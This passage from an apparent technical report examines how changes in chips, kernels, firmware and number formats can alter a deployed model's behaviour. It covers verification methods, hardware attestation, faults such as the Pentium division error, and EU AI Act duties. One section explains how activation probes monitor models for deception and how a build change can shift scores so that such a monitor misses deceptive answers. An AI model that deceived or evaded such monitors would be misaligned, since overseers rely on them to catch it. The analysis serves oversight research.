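Another limitation of TOPLOC is that it checks the model's activations but not how the engine chose each token from them. The top-k fault on Claude's TPU servers occurred at that later step, so the activations could have been correct. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method, Token-DiFR, that covers both steps.

Token-DiFR uses the way engines such as vLLM sample tokens, which is to add a random number to each logit and pick the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so an auditor with the same seed can reproduce them. Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, the totals are 14.50 for "market", 14.48 for "beach" and 12.00 for "bank". The auditor expects "market". If the provider returned "beach", the score for that token is the gap of 0.02, which rounding could explain. If it returned "bank", the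 score is 2.5, which is much less likely to come from rounding. The score is zero when the tokens match, as over 98% do in honest runs.

A single token is rarely enough to show whether a build has been altered, so the auditor averages the scores over a batch. Karvonen and colleagues found the normal range by running the correct build on A100 and H200 GPUs, singly and in groups of four. They then looked for altered builds with scores above that range, allowing false alarms on at most 1% of honest batches. They measured performance with the AUC, which is 1 if altered batches always score higher than honest ones and 0.5 if the scores separate them no better than chance.

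The second method, Activation-DiFR, compresses activations into a few numbers by multiplying them by a random table that both sides share. It needs far fewer tokens than Token-DiFR, but it doesn't check the choice of token. The provider must also modify its software to record the numbers.

| Change | Tokens needed by Token-DiFR | Tokens needed by Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in 4 bits | About 300 | 2 to 4 |
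| KV cache in FP8 | 1,000 to 5,000 | About 4 for Llama 3.1 8B, up to 20 for Qwen3-30B |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | A few thousand on matching hardware | Cannot detect it |

If the tolerance is too wide, the test can miss the temperature change. For Qwen3-30B, Token-DiFR detected the change reliably when the auditor and provider both used H200s. When the normal range also included A100s, the normal differences between the two GPU models were large enough to hide it. Giving more weight to rare large gaps when averaging the scores made the change detectable again, so some of the difficulty came from the choice of statistic.

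Activation checks also require more recorded data when the provider and auditor use different hardware. Detecting an FP8 cache in Qwen3-30B with an AUC of 0.999 required the provider to record 0.28 bytes per token when both sides used H200s, but 7.25 bytes when the provider used A100s and the auditor used H200s. TOPLOC needed 0.56 and 32 bytes respectively.

An exact copy of the provider's hardware and software can have the same faults as the original. If Anthropic had rechecked Claude's answers on TPUs with the same faulty compiler, the recomputation might have reproduced the wrong tokens, leaving the error undetected. A reference on another kind of chip would avoid this but would need a wider tolerance. Using both would be safer where the budget allows.

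Someone also has to decide which differences are acceptable. The difference between running Qwen3-30B on vLLM and on Hugging Face's engine was similar in size to the effect of an FP8 cache. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of the normal range for their main results, and say that users must judge what is acceptable. The same question would arise if a provider openly moved to a new chip. Adding results from the new chip to the normal range would make the chip pass automatically, even if the model no longer refused the same requests.

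Neither study measured refusals, so their tolerances are not direct evidence about safety. A build can give almost the same token probabilities as the original and still respond differently to jailbreaks, as Kaya's half-strength rounding errors showed. A build that passes recomputation may therefore still need behavioural tests.

Both methods require the weights, so customers of closed models cannot run independent checks. The developer could still use the methods to find faults in its own service, or give the weights to an inspector. For open models, anyone can run Token-DiFR on greedy answers without the provider's seed, because there is no random choice to reproduce. At other temperatures, an auditor without the seed can instead check how probable the returned tokens were. Karvonen and colleagues found that this takes about five to ten times as much text to detect changes such as quantisation.

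### Monitors that read activations

Some developers want to read a model's activations while it works, to watch for problems such as deception. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that multiplies each activation at a chosen layer by a fixed weight and adds up the results to give a score. A monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The calculation takes little compute, but the engine has to make the activations available, which a normal API doesn't do. Ong and colleagues had to add code to vLLM to collect them. A faster kernel might combine several operations and never store the activations that a probe needs. On a chip like Taalas's HC1, the designers would probably have to provide a way to read the activations. An optimiser could also remove such access, for the same reason that OpenAI's models left out performance counters.

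Even when the activations are available, a probe calibrated on one build may not work on another. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) on an 8-bit build of Llama 3.1 8B. They say the probes' AUCs will be the same on a different GPU to within their confidence intervals, though not to the last digit.

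This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that a monitor trained on one chip will work on another. The study describes one GPU, an RTX 5090, and gives no table of scores from a second. The statement is also about rerunning the whole experiment, which would train new probes on the second GPU's activations, whereas an operator who moves a working monitor to new hardware would be using the old probe. The confidence intervals are also fairly wide. On a set of role-played lies, the best probe had an AUC of 0.706, with an interval from 0.67 to 0.74.

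The AUC also doesn't depend on the threshold. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm at 2.0, three honest answers score 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8, and two deceptive ones score 2.3 and 2.6. The AUC is 1. If a new build adds 0.4 to every score, the AUC is still 1, because the order hasn't changed, but the third honest answer now scores 2.2 and sets off a false alarm. If the build subtracts 0.4 instead, the first deceptive answer scores 1.9 and the monitor misses it.

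Moving to another GPU with the same number format will probably disturb a probe less than quantisation does. Small rounding errors in thousands of activations partly cancel when the probe adds them up. Quantisation changes the weights in the same way for every prompt, so it could push many scores in the same direction. Bajwa and Poesio used 8-bit weights and didn't test their probes on a 16-bit or 4-bit build.

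An operator can check for this by saving a set of labelled conversations and running them through the new build with the old probe and threshold. False alarms are rare, so measuring their rate takes a large sample. Telling a rate of 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 harmless conversations per build if the samples are independent. Measuring how many lies the monitor still catches may be harder, because the original detection rate is so low. At a threshold that flagged 1% of honest role-played answers, Bajwa and Poesio's best probe caught only 7.8% of the deceptive ones on the original hardware.

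## Inspecting and undoing changes, layer by layer

After a failed recomputation or a jump in harmful answers, an overseer knows that something has changed but usually not where. The next step is to inspect the layers and restore the earlier version of any that has changed for the worse. Changes are generally harder to undo further down the stack, since a text file is easier to replace than a circuit. The pattern is less clear for inspection, because some chips can produce a signed record of their firmware, while many operators publish nothing about their kernels, which are higher in the stack.

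### Kernels, compilers and number formats

Anyone who runs a server can change its kernels, compiler or number format. The engine's maintainers can also change these, and a new version of the engine may include many new kernels. The chip designer, who supplies libraries of ready-made kernels, can make changes too. These changes don't have to go through a factory, and they can reach every server within hours.

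The operator keeps the only record of changes to a kernel. Software teams normally use version control, which stores each edit with its date and author, so an inspector with access can read the exact difference between two versions. The inspector can check that the code on the server matches the code in the archive by comparing their hashes. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, which is 384 bits long for the common function SHA-384. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

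Matching fingerprints still don't show which kernel ran. Some engines time several kernels at startup and keep the fastest, so two servers with identical files can use different ones. Changing a compiler setting may also produce different instructions from the same code. The inspector therefore needs the compiled build and a log of which kernels the engine selected, as well as the source code. Chip designers distribute some of their libraries only in compiled form, which an outsider can fingerprint but not easily read.

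To undo a change, the operator reinstalls the earlier build and restarts the server. Anthropic ended one fault on its TPU servers by reversing a misconfiguration eight days after deploying it, and finding the problem seems to have taken most of that time. The operator loses any speed the new version had gained, but otherwise pays only for engineers' time. But kernels depend on the driver, the program through which the operating system controls the chip, so restoring an old kernel may require restoring an old driver. Installing a driver can also change the firmware.

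### How a chip reports its firmware

Data-centre chips generally accept only firmware digitally signed by the chip's designer, so a cloud operator can choose between signed versions but can't install its own.

Many chips also keep a record of what they started with. In measured boot, the chip hashes each piece of firmware before running it. Attestation is the signed report that the chip then gives to anyone checking it. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specifies an open design for the part of a chip that does both jobs, and CHIPS Alliance intends it for data-centre CPUs, GPUs and TPUs. In outline, the process works like this:

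1. When the power comes on, the chip runs code from read-only memory, which nobody can change after manufacture.
2. That code checks the signatures on Caliptra's own firmware, records its hash and starts it.
3. Each further piece of firmware loads the next one, checks its signature, deposits its hash in Caliptra and only then runs it.
4. A verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip returns the number and the hashes, signed with a private key that never leaves the chip.
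5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with reference values, which are the hashes of the versions it is willing to accept.

The firmware has to be hashed before it runs, because malicious firmware that was already running could falsify its own record. The random number stops anyone from replaying a report made before a change.

Caliptra also ties its signing keys to the firmware. It starts with a secret K₀, derived from a value unique to each chip, and computes

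K₁ = HMAC(K₀, hash of the first firmware and the chip's security state)

where HMAC is a function that mixes a secret with other data so that nobody can work backwards to the secret. The first firmware then mixes K₁ with the hash of the main firmware to get K₂, from which it derives another signing key. If someone alters the main firmware, K₂ changes and so does the key, and the chip can no longer sign as it did before. The first firmware keeps K₁ to itself, so compromised main firmware can't sign in its place. The security state covers such things as whether debugging is unlocked, since that might let an operator read a customer's data inside the chip.

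Nvidia's GPUs work similarly. According to Nvidia, their measurements include hardware settings, the firmware stored on the card, the chip's state at start-up and while running, and the low-level code that the driver loads onto the chip. Nvidia's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* describes the files of reference values for its Hopper and Blackwell chips, with an example for driver version 590.16 on the Blackwell GB100. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the result of a check includes the driver and firmware versions and a field that reads "success" or "fail" for the comparison with the reference values.

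The reference values are public, and a wiki page of the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, shows how to look them up by product and version. A safety tester could therefore record the firmware hashes of the machine on which a model passed its tests, and an inspector could later compare them with those of the machine in service. Few operators offer a comparable way to check their kernels.

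A new hash shows only that the firmware changed. The change could be a corrected typing error or a new table of voltages, and the inspector needs the source code to find out which. Caliptra's source code is public, but chip designers keep much of their other firmware secret.

### What attestation leaves out

Nvidia says attestation proves that a GPU is genuine and running authentic Nvidia firmware. Here, "genuine" means that the chip holds a key certified by Nvidia, not that its circuits work as their designers intended.

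A chip computes its measurements by hashing code and settings, so they don't cover circuits such as multipliers. If two chips run the same firmware and one has a damaged multiplier that sometimes gives the wrong product, both would return the same hashes. The hashes would also match if the designer had altered the multiplier between two batches. A designer can give each batch a different revision number and include it in the chip's report, but an inspector would still have to rely on the designer's account of what had changed.

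Caliptra's specification covers many physical attacks, such as probing the pins or heating the package. It excludes attacks that involve opening the package to reach the circuits.

The bigger weakness is that the report depends on the designer, who makes the chip, certifies its identity, signs its firmware and publishes the reference values. Attestation is good protection against an intruder or a cloud operator who swaps the firmware, but little protection against the designer, whose changes an overseer may most want to check.

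Kernels, such as the programs that multiply matrices, are also outside the GPU's report. According to a reply in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, the GPU signs measurements of its stored firmware, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads, but Nvidia's attestation doesn't check the driver directly. Nvidia's own list is consistent with this and doesn't mention matrix multiplication programs either.

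Another part of the server can fill this gap. Intel describes a setup where a customer's program runs in a protected virtual machine on an Intel processor and uses an Nvidia GPU. Intel and Nvidia each provide a separate verification service. If the software that the virtual machine starts from includes the engine and its kernels, the virtual machine's measurement could reveal a change to them. The operator would have to keep that software fixed and publish its hash.

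A missing attestation report isn't proof of tampering. Caliptra can store at most eight measurements before its own main firmware is running, and a chip that needs more has to switch attestation off until its next full restart.

### When the chip refuses older firmware

Security engineers often try to prevent anyone from undoing a firmware update by reinstalling the previous version. An old version still carries a valid signature, so an attacker who controls the delivery of firmware could install one with a known weakness and then exploit it.

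CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* describes the usual defence. Each release carries a security version number, and the chip stores the lowest number it will accept. If the chip is running number 10 and the minimum is 7, the operator can still go back to 7, 8 or 9, but the chip rejects 6.

The chip stores the minimum in one-time fuses, each of which can change from 0 to 1 but never back. To store 7 it burns seven fuses, and to raise the minimum to 8 it burns one more. Restarting the chip or selling it to a new owner doesn't reset them. According to the specification, a release that raises the minimum by mistake "cannot be undone". The only remedy is another release with a high enough number.

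This can interfere with safety testing. Suppose a model passed its tests on firmware number 6. The chip designer then issues number 8, which raises the minimum to 7, and the operator installs it. A month later, an auditor finds that the model complies with more harmful requests than it did in testing. The operator can't go back to number 6. The chip designer would have to sign a new release that behaves like the old one, and may have other priorities.

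Operators can avoid the problem by testing first and raising the minimum afterwards. For components outside Caliptra, the specification allows this by letting a release set a minimum lower than its own number. For Caliptra's own firmware, the chip raises the minimum to match when a release with a higher number first starts, so the designer can keep the option of reverting only by leaving the number unchanged. That seems reasonable for an update that saves power and fixes no security flaw.

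### From RTL to layout

Only the chip designer can change a circuit, and before tape-out the designer can undo a change about as easily as a programmer can. Engineers keep the RTL, which is text, in a detailed but private version-control history, so they can restore an earlier version of a multiplier and rerun the checks, whether a person or an AI system wrote the current one.

A design goes through several forms between the RTL and the factory, and engineers compare each form with the one before it. Equivalence checking first compares the RTL with the gates that synthesis produces. It then compares the gates before and after other tools move and resize them and add circuits for testing. Finally, a program examines the shapes that the factory will print, works out which transistors they will form and how the wires will connect them, and compares this circuit with the list of gates. If all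 the comparisons succeed, the layout should do what the RTL describes.

An auditor with access to the files could repeat these comparisons using another company's tools. That would be a stronger inspection than any available for most kernels, but it would still miss a mistake already in the RTL.

### The Pentium division fault

Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, used a new, faster method of division. At each step it looked up the next digit of the answer in a table with 2,048 entries. Five entries that should have held a 2 held a 0. About one random division in 9 billion used one of these entries, and the error then usually appeared in the ninth or tenth digit of the answer, or in the fourth in the worst cases.

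Intel blamed a script that had left out five entries while copying the table into the circuit. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) gives a different explanation, based on reconstructing the table from the pattern of transistors seen under a microscope. The table lacked 16 entries, 11 of which did no harm. The missing entries follow a line that Intel's engineers would have drawn if they had made a mathematical mistake about where one region of the table ended.

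Comparing the finished circuit with the intended table would have exposed the fault if a script dropped the entries, but not if the table itself was wrong. In that case, engineers would have had to check the table against the mathematics of division. The microscope evidence favours a mathematical mistake in the table, so equivalence checking alone would probably have missed the fault.

Random testing could also have caught the fault. The rule used earlier for rare failures gives about 27 billion random divisions for a 95% chance of hitting it. A finished chip doing a million divisions a second would need seven and a half hours. Simulating the circuit before manufacture is far slower, so the same test could have taken years. Intel's own testing found the fault in May 1994, when the chip was already on sale.

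By then nobody could repair the chips, because the Pentium's microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out its instructions, was in read-only memory. Intel revised the circuit without announcing the fault, and by early November the latest Pentiums had the correction. Meanwhile, a mathematics professor, Thomas Nicely, had noticed wrong answers in his research and emailed people about them. Intel at first offered replacements only to customers who could show that they needed accurate division. IBM stopped shipping computers with the chip on 12 December, and within a week Intel gave way and offered everyone a replacement. The episode cost Intel $475 million.

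Intel fixed the table by removing hundreds of transistors, according to *Intel's $475 million error*, although newspapers reported that it had added them. Filling all the unused entries with 2s made the table more regular, so the circuit needed only 74 rows of transistors instead of the 112 in the faulty one. The published accounts of both the fault and the repair were apparently wrong for 30 years, and only a physical inspection corrected them.

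Intel's next processor, the Pentium Pro of 1995, could load up to 60 replacement microcode instructions at start-up. Intel added this feature for debugging but came to value it as a way to correct faults in chips it had already sold.

### Photographing a finished chip

Someone with access to a chip's design could also alter it deliberately before manufacture, and security researchers have tested whether photographs of the finished chip would reveal the change. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a 2023 study in which Endres Puschner, Steffen Becker and colleagues compared chips with their design files. The chips came from four generations of manufacturing technology, nominally 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres.

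The team couldn't alter the chips after manufacture, so one member changed the design files to create 40 small differences between the files and the chips. The other members didn't know what the differences were or where to find them. They stripped the chips down with chemicals and mechanical tools, took several thousand images of the lowest layers with an electron microscope, and used software to compare each logic cell with the design.

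| | Result |
|---|---|
| Differences found | 37 of 40 |
| Differences missed | 3, all on the 28-nanometre chip |
| False alarms | 500 |
| Cells examined | More than 1.5 million |

The false-alarm rate is low, at about one cell in 3,000, but only 7% of the software's 537 alarms were real, and somebody would have to check each one. At one false alarm per 3,000 cells, a chip with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000.

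Modern accelerators would be harder to inspect in other ways. OpenAI's Jalapeño uses a 3-nanometre process, several generations beyond the 28-nanometre process where the three misses occurred. On the 28-nanometre chip, a speck of dust or a hair could already hide a whole row of cells. The researchers expect cleaner rooms, specialised microscopes and machine learning to improve the results, and they published their images so that others could try. They photographed only the lowest layers, where the cells are, so they would probably have missed a change confined to the wiring above.

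The Pentium investigation went further in one respect, because it recovered what a circuit computes without a design file. It covered one small part of a 1993 chip, and the investigator found reading that part transistor by transistor "somewhat tedious".

Preparing a chip for the microscope destroys it, so an inspector has to examine a sample and assume that the chips put into use are the same. That's a fair assumption for a change to the design, which would be in every chip made from the same masks, but a poor one for anything that varies from chip to chip. If 1% of the chips in a delivery were different, an inspector would have to destroy about 300 to have a 95% chance of including one. For defects of the kind that Google and Meta found in about one chip in 1,000, that would mean destroying about 3,000, so repeated tests of the chips in use make more sense.

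### Damage that an update could not repair

The Pentium's successors have replaceable microcode, but by 2024 some of Intel's 13th and 14th generation desktop processors had begun to crash because of a fault that new microcode could stop but not reverse. These processors are not AI accelerators, but accelerators also depend on low-level code to manage their voltage.

In *Intel Core 13th and 14th Gen Desktop Instability Root Cause Update*, Hannaford traced the crashes to a circuit that distributes the clock signal within the processor. High voltage and temperature aged this circuit too quickly. The chip then needed a higher minimum voltage to work reliably, and crashed when the voltage was too low. One cause was motherboards that supplied too much power, but the others he listed were in Intel's microcode and the start-up firmware that works with it. Intel confirmed in *Link to Summary Article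 for Gen 13/14 K-SKU Desktop Processors* that a microcode algorithm had been requesting incorrect voltages.

| Date in 2024 | Correction |
|---|---|
| May | Recommended power settings for motherboards |
| June | Microcode 0x125, for processors that ran too fast when hot |
| August | Microcode 0x129, which limits voltage requests above 1.55 volts |
| September | Microcode 0x12B, for high voltages when the processor is nearly idle |

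Intel called the August update a preventative measure for processors that weren't yet showing symptoms. It referred owners of unstable processors to customer support and extended the warranty. TechRadar's *Intel admits damage to unstable 14th-gen and 13th-gen CPUs is permanent* goes further than Intel did. Tom's Hardware had reported that the damage was irreversible, and Hannaford didn't deny it when The Verge asked him. He also said the update might make some affected processors more stable. Still, Intel's explanation makes a full repair by software very unlikely, because a new voltage limit can slow a circuit's ageing but can't reverse it.

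A rollback would have failed for the same reason. Suppose a healthy processor needs 1.20 volts at a certain speed and normally gets 1.30. After a year of excessive voltage, it needs 1.35. No version of Intel's microcode, new or old, would lower that requirement. The owner could run the chip more slowly or replace it.

Even finding the damaged chips was difficult. Intel said there was no practical way to tell, on a computer in use, whether voltage or a separate manufacturing fault with similar symptoms had damaged a processor. In August it was still looking for ways to identify affected processors. The updates took weeks to reach users because each motherboard maker had to test and distribute them. A cloud company could install an update on its own machines faster, but it would have to restart them.

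Intel's case resembles the danger of a power-saving update described earlier, except that low-level code supplied too much voltage instead of too little. It also shows that the effects of a firmware change can remain after the firmware is replaced. If an overseer restored the tested version after such a change, the hashes would match even though the chip itself had changed.

### The cost of a new revision

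When a fault is in the circuit itself, the designer has to revise the silicon. Chip companies rarely publish what a revision costs, but a full set of masks for an advanced process costs millions of dollars, and the engineers also have to repeat their checks. Designers can save money by changing only the wiring and reusing the transistor masks. They often scatter spare gates around the chip for this purpose.

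The minimum delay in changing a chip is probably close to the two months that Taalas claims to need for a chip with two new masks. OpenAI had software running on Jalapeño a few months after tape-out, but revising a chip, testing it and producing it in large numbers takes longer. Intel had corrected Pentiums on the market within about six months of finding the division fault.

Replacing the chips already in use can cost far more than designing the new ones. If accelerators cost $30,000 each, replacing 16,000 of them would cost $480 million, about what the Pentium fault cost Intel. The operator would also lose the use of the machines while waiting for replacements, and have to test its models on the new revision.

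Owners can often avoid this by working around the fault in a higher layer. Intel suggested a software workaround for the few Pentium users who needed exact division. A later Pentium fault, which let a certain sequence of instructions freeze the computer, needed only an operating-system update. In the 1980s Intel sold 386 processors that sometimes multiplied 32-bit numbers wrongly, but labelled them for 16-bit software only. On an accelerator, engineers could write a slower kernel that avoids a faulty operation. This works only if they know about the fault, and the new kernel may slightly change a model's answers.

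### One inspection for a million chips

Silicon is arguably the easiest layer to oversee. A handful of companies design nearly all AI accelerators, and even fewer factories can make them. A design stays the same for a year or more. Every chip made from it has the same intended circuits, so one thorough inspection could cover a million chips. Kernels, by contrast, come from many more people and can change every week.

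Inspecting silicon could cost far less than inspecting kernels. Suppose inspecting an accelerator's circuits costs $5 million and the designer sells a million chips. That is a one-time cost of $5 a chip. If checking a new set of kernels costs $20,000 and 50 operators each change theirs once a month, the checks cost $12 million a year, and each result is out of date within weeks.

Caliptra shows that such an inspection is possible. CHIPS Alliance (2025) says in conference slides that auditors have examined Caliptra's RTL, read-only code and firmware. The design is open, so anyone who distrusts the auditors can inspect it themselves. Chipmakers are supposed to adopt it without modification, so all their customers benefit from the same work.

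But Caliptra is a small security block within a much larger chip. The designs of the matrix units that do a model's arithmetic are usually secret, so only their designers can inspect them once on behalf of all users. The Caliptra specification also doesn't cover how each chipmaker turns the open RTL into silicon, so the audit checks the RTL and not the finished circuit. Because copies of a chip share only the intended design, the audit can't find the one chip in a thousand that miscalculates, or one that has aged.

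Having few makers shortens the list of companies to inspect, but a mistake by one of them affects a large share of the world's AI models at once, and customers may be unable to get a replacement elsewhere. The slow pace of change is also less certain now that AI systems help to write RTL.

Lower layers are therefore not always harder to audit. An inspector with the design files can learn more about a circuit than about most kernels, and the work of inspecting it is spread over many more machines, but the circuit is almost unreadable without those files. Changes to lower layers are harder to undo, except in circuits that haven't yet gone to the factory, which are as easy to restore as software. The times below are rough estimates, counted from when engineers have found the cause.

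| | Hardware-specific software | Firmware | Circuit design before tape-out | Manufactured chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change it | Operator, engine's maintainers, chip designer | Chip designer writes and signs it, operator installs it | Chip designer | Nobody can edit it, but it ages and operators swap chips |
| Record left | Version control and logs, usually private | Version numbers and hashes, some of them public | Version control and test results, private | Revision and serial numbers, maintenance logs |
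| How to inspect it | Read the code, compare hashes, run tests | Attestation, plus reading the code if it is open | Equivalence checking and simulation | Repeated tests, or imaging that destroys the chip |
| How to undo a change | Reinstall the old build | Reinstall the old version, unless anti-rollback blocks it | Restore the old RTL and repeat the checks | Replace the chip or work around the fault |
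| Time | Minutes to days | Hours to weeks, or longer if the designer must issue a new release | Days to weeks | Months for a new revision |
| Main cost | Engineers' time and lost speed | Restarts and new tests | Engineers' time and a possible delay to tape-out | New masks and replacement chips, possibly hundreds of millions of dollars |

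## What current rules require when the hardware changes

Suppose a developer has tested a model at 16 bits on Nvidia GPUs and has any approvals it needs. The developer then rounds the model's weights to four bits and moves it to another company's chip, without retraining it. Does the developer have to tell anyone, repeat the tests or ask for permission?

Rules written for AI hardly mention chips or number formats, so what they require when the hardware changes usually depends on how one interprets words such as "substantial". Aviation, medicine and the car industry have dealt with hardware changes for decades, and their rules are clearer.

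| Rules | Tell anyone? | Retest? | Get approval? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Only an outside assessor, if the system has one | In effect, yes | Only if the change affects compliance, and the provider usually assesses itself | Mostly interpretation |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The AI Office, if the risks have changed | Not directly | No | Interpretation |
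| California's SB 53 | The public, if the developer considers the change substantial | As its own framework requires | No | The developer sets the criteria |
| AI companies' own frameworks | No | Usually not | No | Interpretation |
| Aviation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Explicit |
| US medical devices | If the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Yes | In the same cases | Explicit test, but it takes judgement to apply |
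| Cars (ISO 26262) | No | Yes | No | Explicit |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used in areas listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and policing. Others are safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. The example here is a system that ranks job applicants, because a general chatbot usually isn't high-risk. Before selling the system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks it against requirements on accuracy, robustness, human oversight and other matters.

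The provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as a change, made once the system is on the market, that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". The change must also affect compliance with the requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

A new chip doesn't change the system's purpose, which is still to rank applicants. The remaining questions are whether the provider planned the move and whether it affects compliance. The effects of 4-bit rounding vary so much that the provider can't answer the second question without testing the new build. The Act doesn't specifically require retesting after a hardware change, but a provider that skipped the tests would have no good basis for claiming that the system still complied.

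The Act is inconsistent about how likely an effect has to be. Under Article 3, a change counts if compliance "is affected", while the European Commission's *Recital 128* page refers to a change that "may affect" it. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties by themselves. Recital 128 gives "change of operating system or software architecture" as an example and doesn't mention hardware. It still supports the view that the chip move could count, because new kernels and a new number format can easily alter a model's output more than a new operating system would.

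The best counterargument comes from older product law, from which the Act borrows the concept. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, summarises the Commission's guide to those rules. Under that guide, a change is substantial if it takes a product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. A software update can count as maintenance if the product still complies. On this reading, a 4-bit build that made a few more harmless mistakes could count as maintenance, but one that started ranking women lower could not.

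CERRE also suggests how the Commission could classify changes, listing those to the model, the system around it, the safeguards and the organisation running it. The list has no layer for hardware, but the same reasoning would apply to it. In one of CERRE's examples, a personnel department adjusts a hiring system's scoring through an ordinary settings menu, which may change the risks even though nobody has touched the code or the training data.

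In another example, an update improves a hospital system that rates patients' risk before surgery. A second system, which uses those ratings to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward, may then work less well even though nobody has changed it. The activation monitors described earlier could have the same problem after a model moves to a new chip.

In a June 2026 paper, CERRE reported that the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification, so these could still mention hardware. The paper is part of a series that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which both design chips, although the author takes sole responsibility for the paper.

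### Documents, assessors and suppliers

The Act is more explicit about the technical documentation that providers of high-risk systems must keep. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the required contents, which include "the description of the hardware on which the AI system is intended to run", versions of relevant software or firmware, and relevant changes the provider makes during the system's life. The developer in the test case would therefore have to update its documents, which would otherwise describe the wrong chip.

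Annex IV of the EU AI Act, which lists what a provider's technical documentation must contain, doesn't mention number formats or kernels, although a careful provider could describe them under the system's design. Updating the documentation doesn't itself inform anyone of a change. Authorities can ask to see the documentation, but customers generally can't.

A provider might avoid a new assessment by planning the move from the start. Annex IV requires a detailed description of any "pre-determined changes", so the original assessment could cover a 4-bit build on a second chip. The text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page expressly exempts such changes only for systems that continue to learn after release, and the model in the test case does not. But the general definition in Article 3, which isn't limited to systems that learn, also excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned.

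CERRE points out that this lets providers choose strategically how broad to make the first assessment. Annex IV makes it harder for a provider to claim that its system runs on any accelerator at any precision, because it requires signed test reports that also cover the pre-determined changes. A provider that lists a chip should therefore have tested the system on it.

If the move does count as a substantial modification, the provider of a hiring system would do the new assessment itself. Article 43 sends most of the uses in Annex III through internal control, without an outside assessor. The main exception is biometric identification and similar uses. There the provider may need a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to check products, unless it has fully applied official standards. (The Commission's page still shows the text of Article 43 from before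 this year's amendments.)

The European Commission's *Annex VII* page contains the Act's clearest duty to report a change. A provider whose system has a certificate from a notified body must tell that body before making any change that "could affect" compliance. The notified body then decides whether the system needs a new assessment or just a supplement to its certificate. The duty also applies if the provider "otherwise becomes aware" of such a change, which could include a cloud operator moving the system to different chips.

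If someone other than the original provider, such as a cloud company, substantially modifies a high-risk system, they become the provider of the modified system and take on the legal duties. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, the original provider must then share technical documentation and known failure modes with the new provider and give it access for testing.

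The Omnibus also revised a rule on suppliers. A provider and any company that supplies "tools, services, components, or processes" for its high-risk system must agree in writing what information and help the supplier will give. This may be the most useful rule in the Act for a provider that wants to hear about changes in the lower layers. It could plausibly cover a cloud operator's choice of chip, or even a chip designer's firmware, though the text mentions neither. Suppliers that publish free, open-source tools are exempt, which seems to leave out engines such as vLLM.

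None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Union moved the starting date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by then stay outside the rules unless they later undergo "significant changes in their designs", a phrase the original Act treats as equivalent in substance to substantial modification. So if a company sells its hiring system in 2026 and moves it to a new chip in 2028, the move could bring the system under the Act's high-risk rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their designs change.

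### Counting changes by training compute

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Developers have had to follow these rules since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers for violations since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus did not change either date.

Commission guidelines explain when a modified general-purpose model gets a new provider. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, anything the original developer later does to its model is part of that model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. The guidelines give fine-tuning as an example. If the rule covers further training, it almost certainly covers rounding the weights and loading them onto another chip.

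The rule for other companies depends on computation. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Training takes about six operations per weight for every token of text, so a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens needs

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ operations

A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. A method such as GPTQ might run 260,000 tokens of sample text through the model, which takes only about two operations per weight for each token:

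2 × 8 billion × 260,000 ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁵ operations

That is almost 60 million times below the threshold, even if running sample text counts as training. Plain rounding uses no sample text. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that a company that can't estimate the original compute should use a fixed threshold, which is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk, meaning risks on a very large scale, and a third of 10²³ for others. Quantisation would use far less compute than either threshold.

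Compute is a reasonably good sign that somebody has taught a model new skills, but it reveals almost nothing about the effects of rounding. Kadadekar's worst GPTQ build lost most of its refusals after a trivial amount of computation. A cloud company could reasonably rely on the European Commission's *General FAQ*, which says that companies become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and gives the one-third compute threshold as the specific test. One could argue that a build like Kadadekar's should still count, because Freshfields describes the underlying test as a significant change in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, with compute as a sign of that change.

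### The Code of Practice

Developers whose models pose systemic risk have further duties, and most of the large ones have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out how to meet them. A signatory sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers a model's risks acceptable, and must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe the explanation no longer holds. The Code's examples of such grounds include material changes in what a model can do, what it tends to do, or which tools and resources it can use.

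The examples don't include a new chip or number format, but a clear drop in refusals of harmful requests should still require an update, because refusing them is something a model tends to do. For a deliberate change, the developer must complete the update and the risk assessment behind it before making the change available. In the test case, the developer would have to tell the AI Office and reassess the model but wouldn't need permission.

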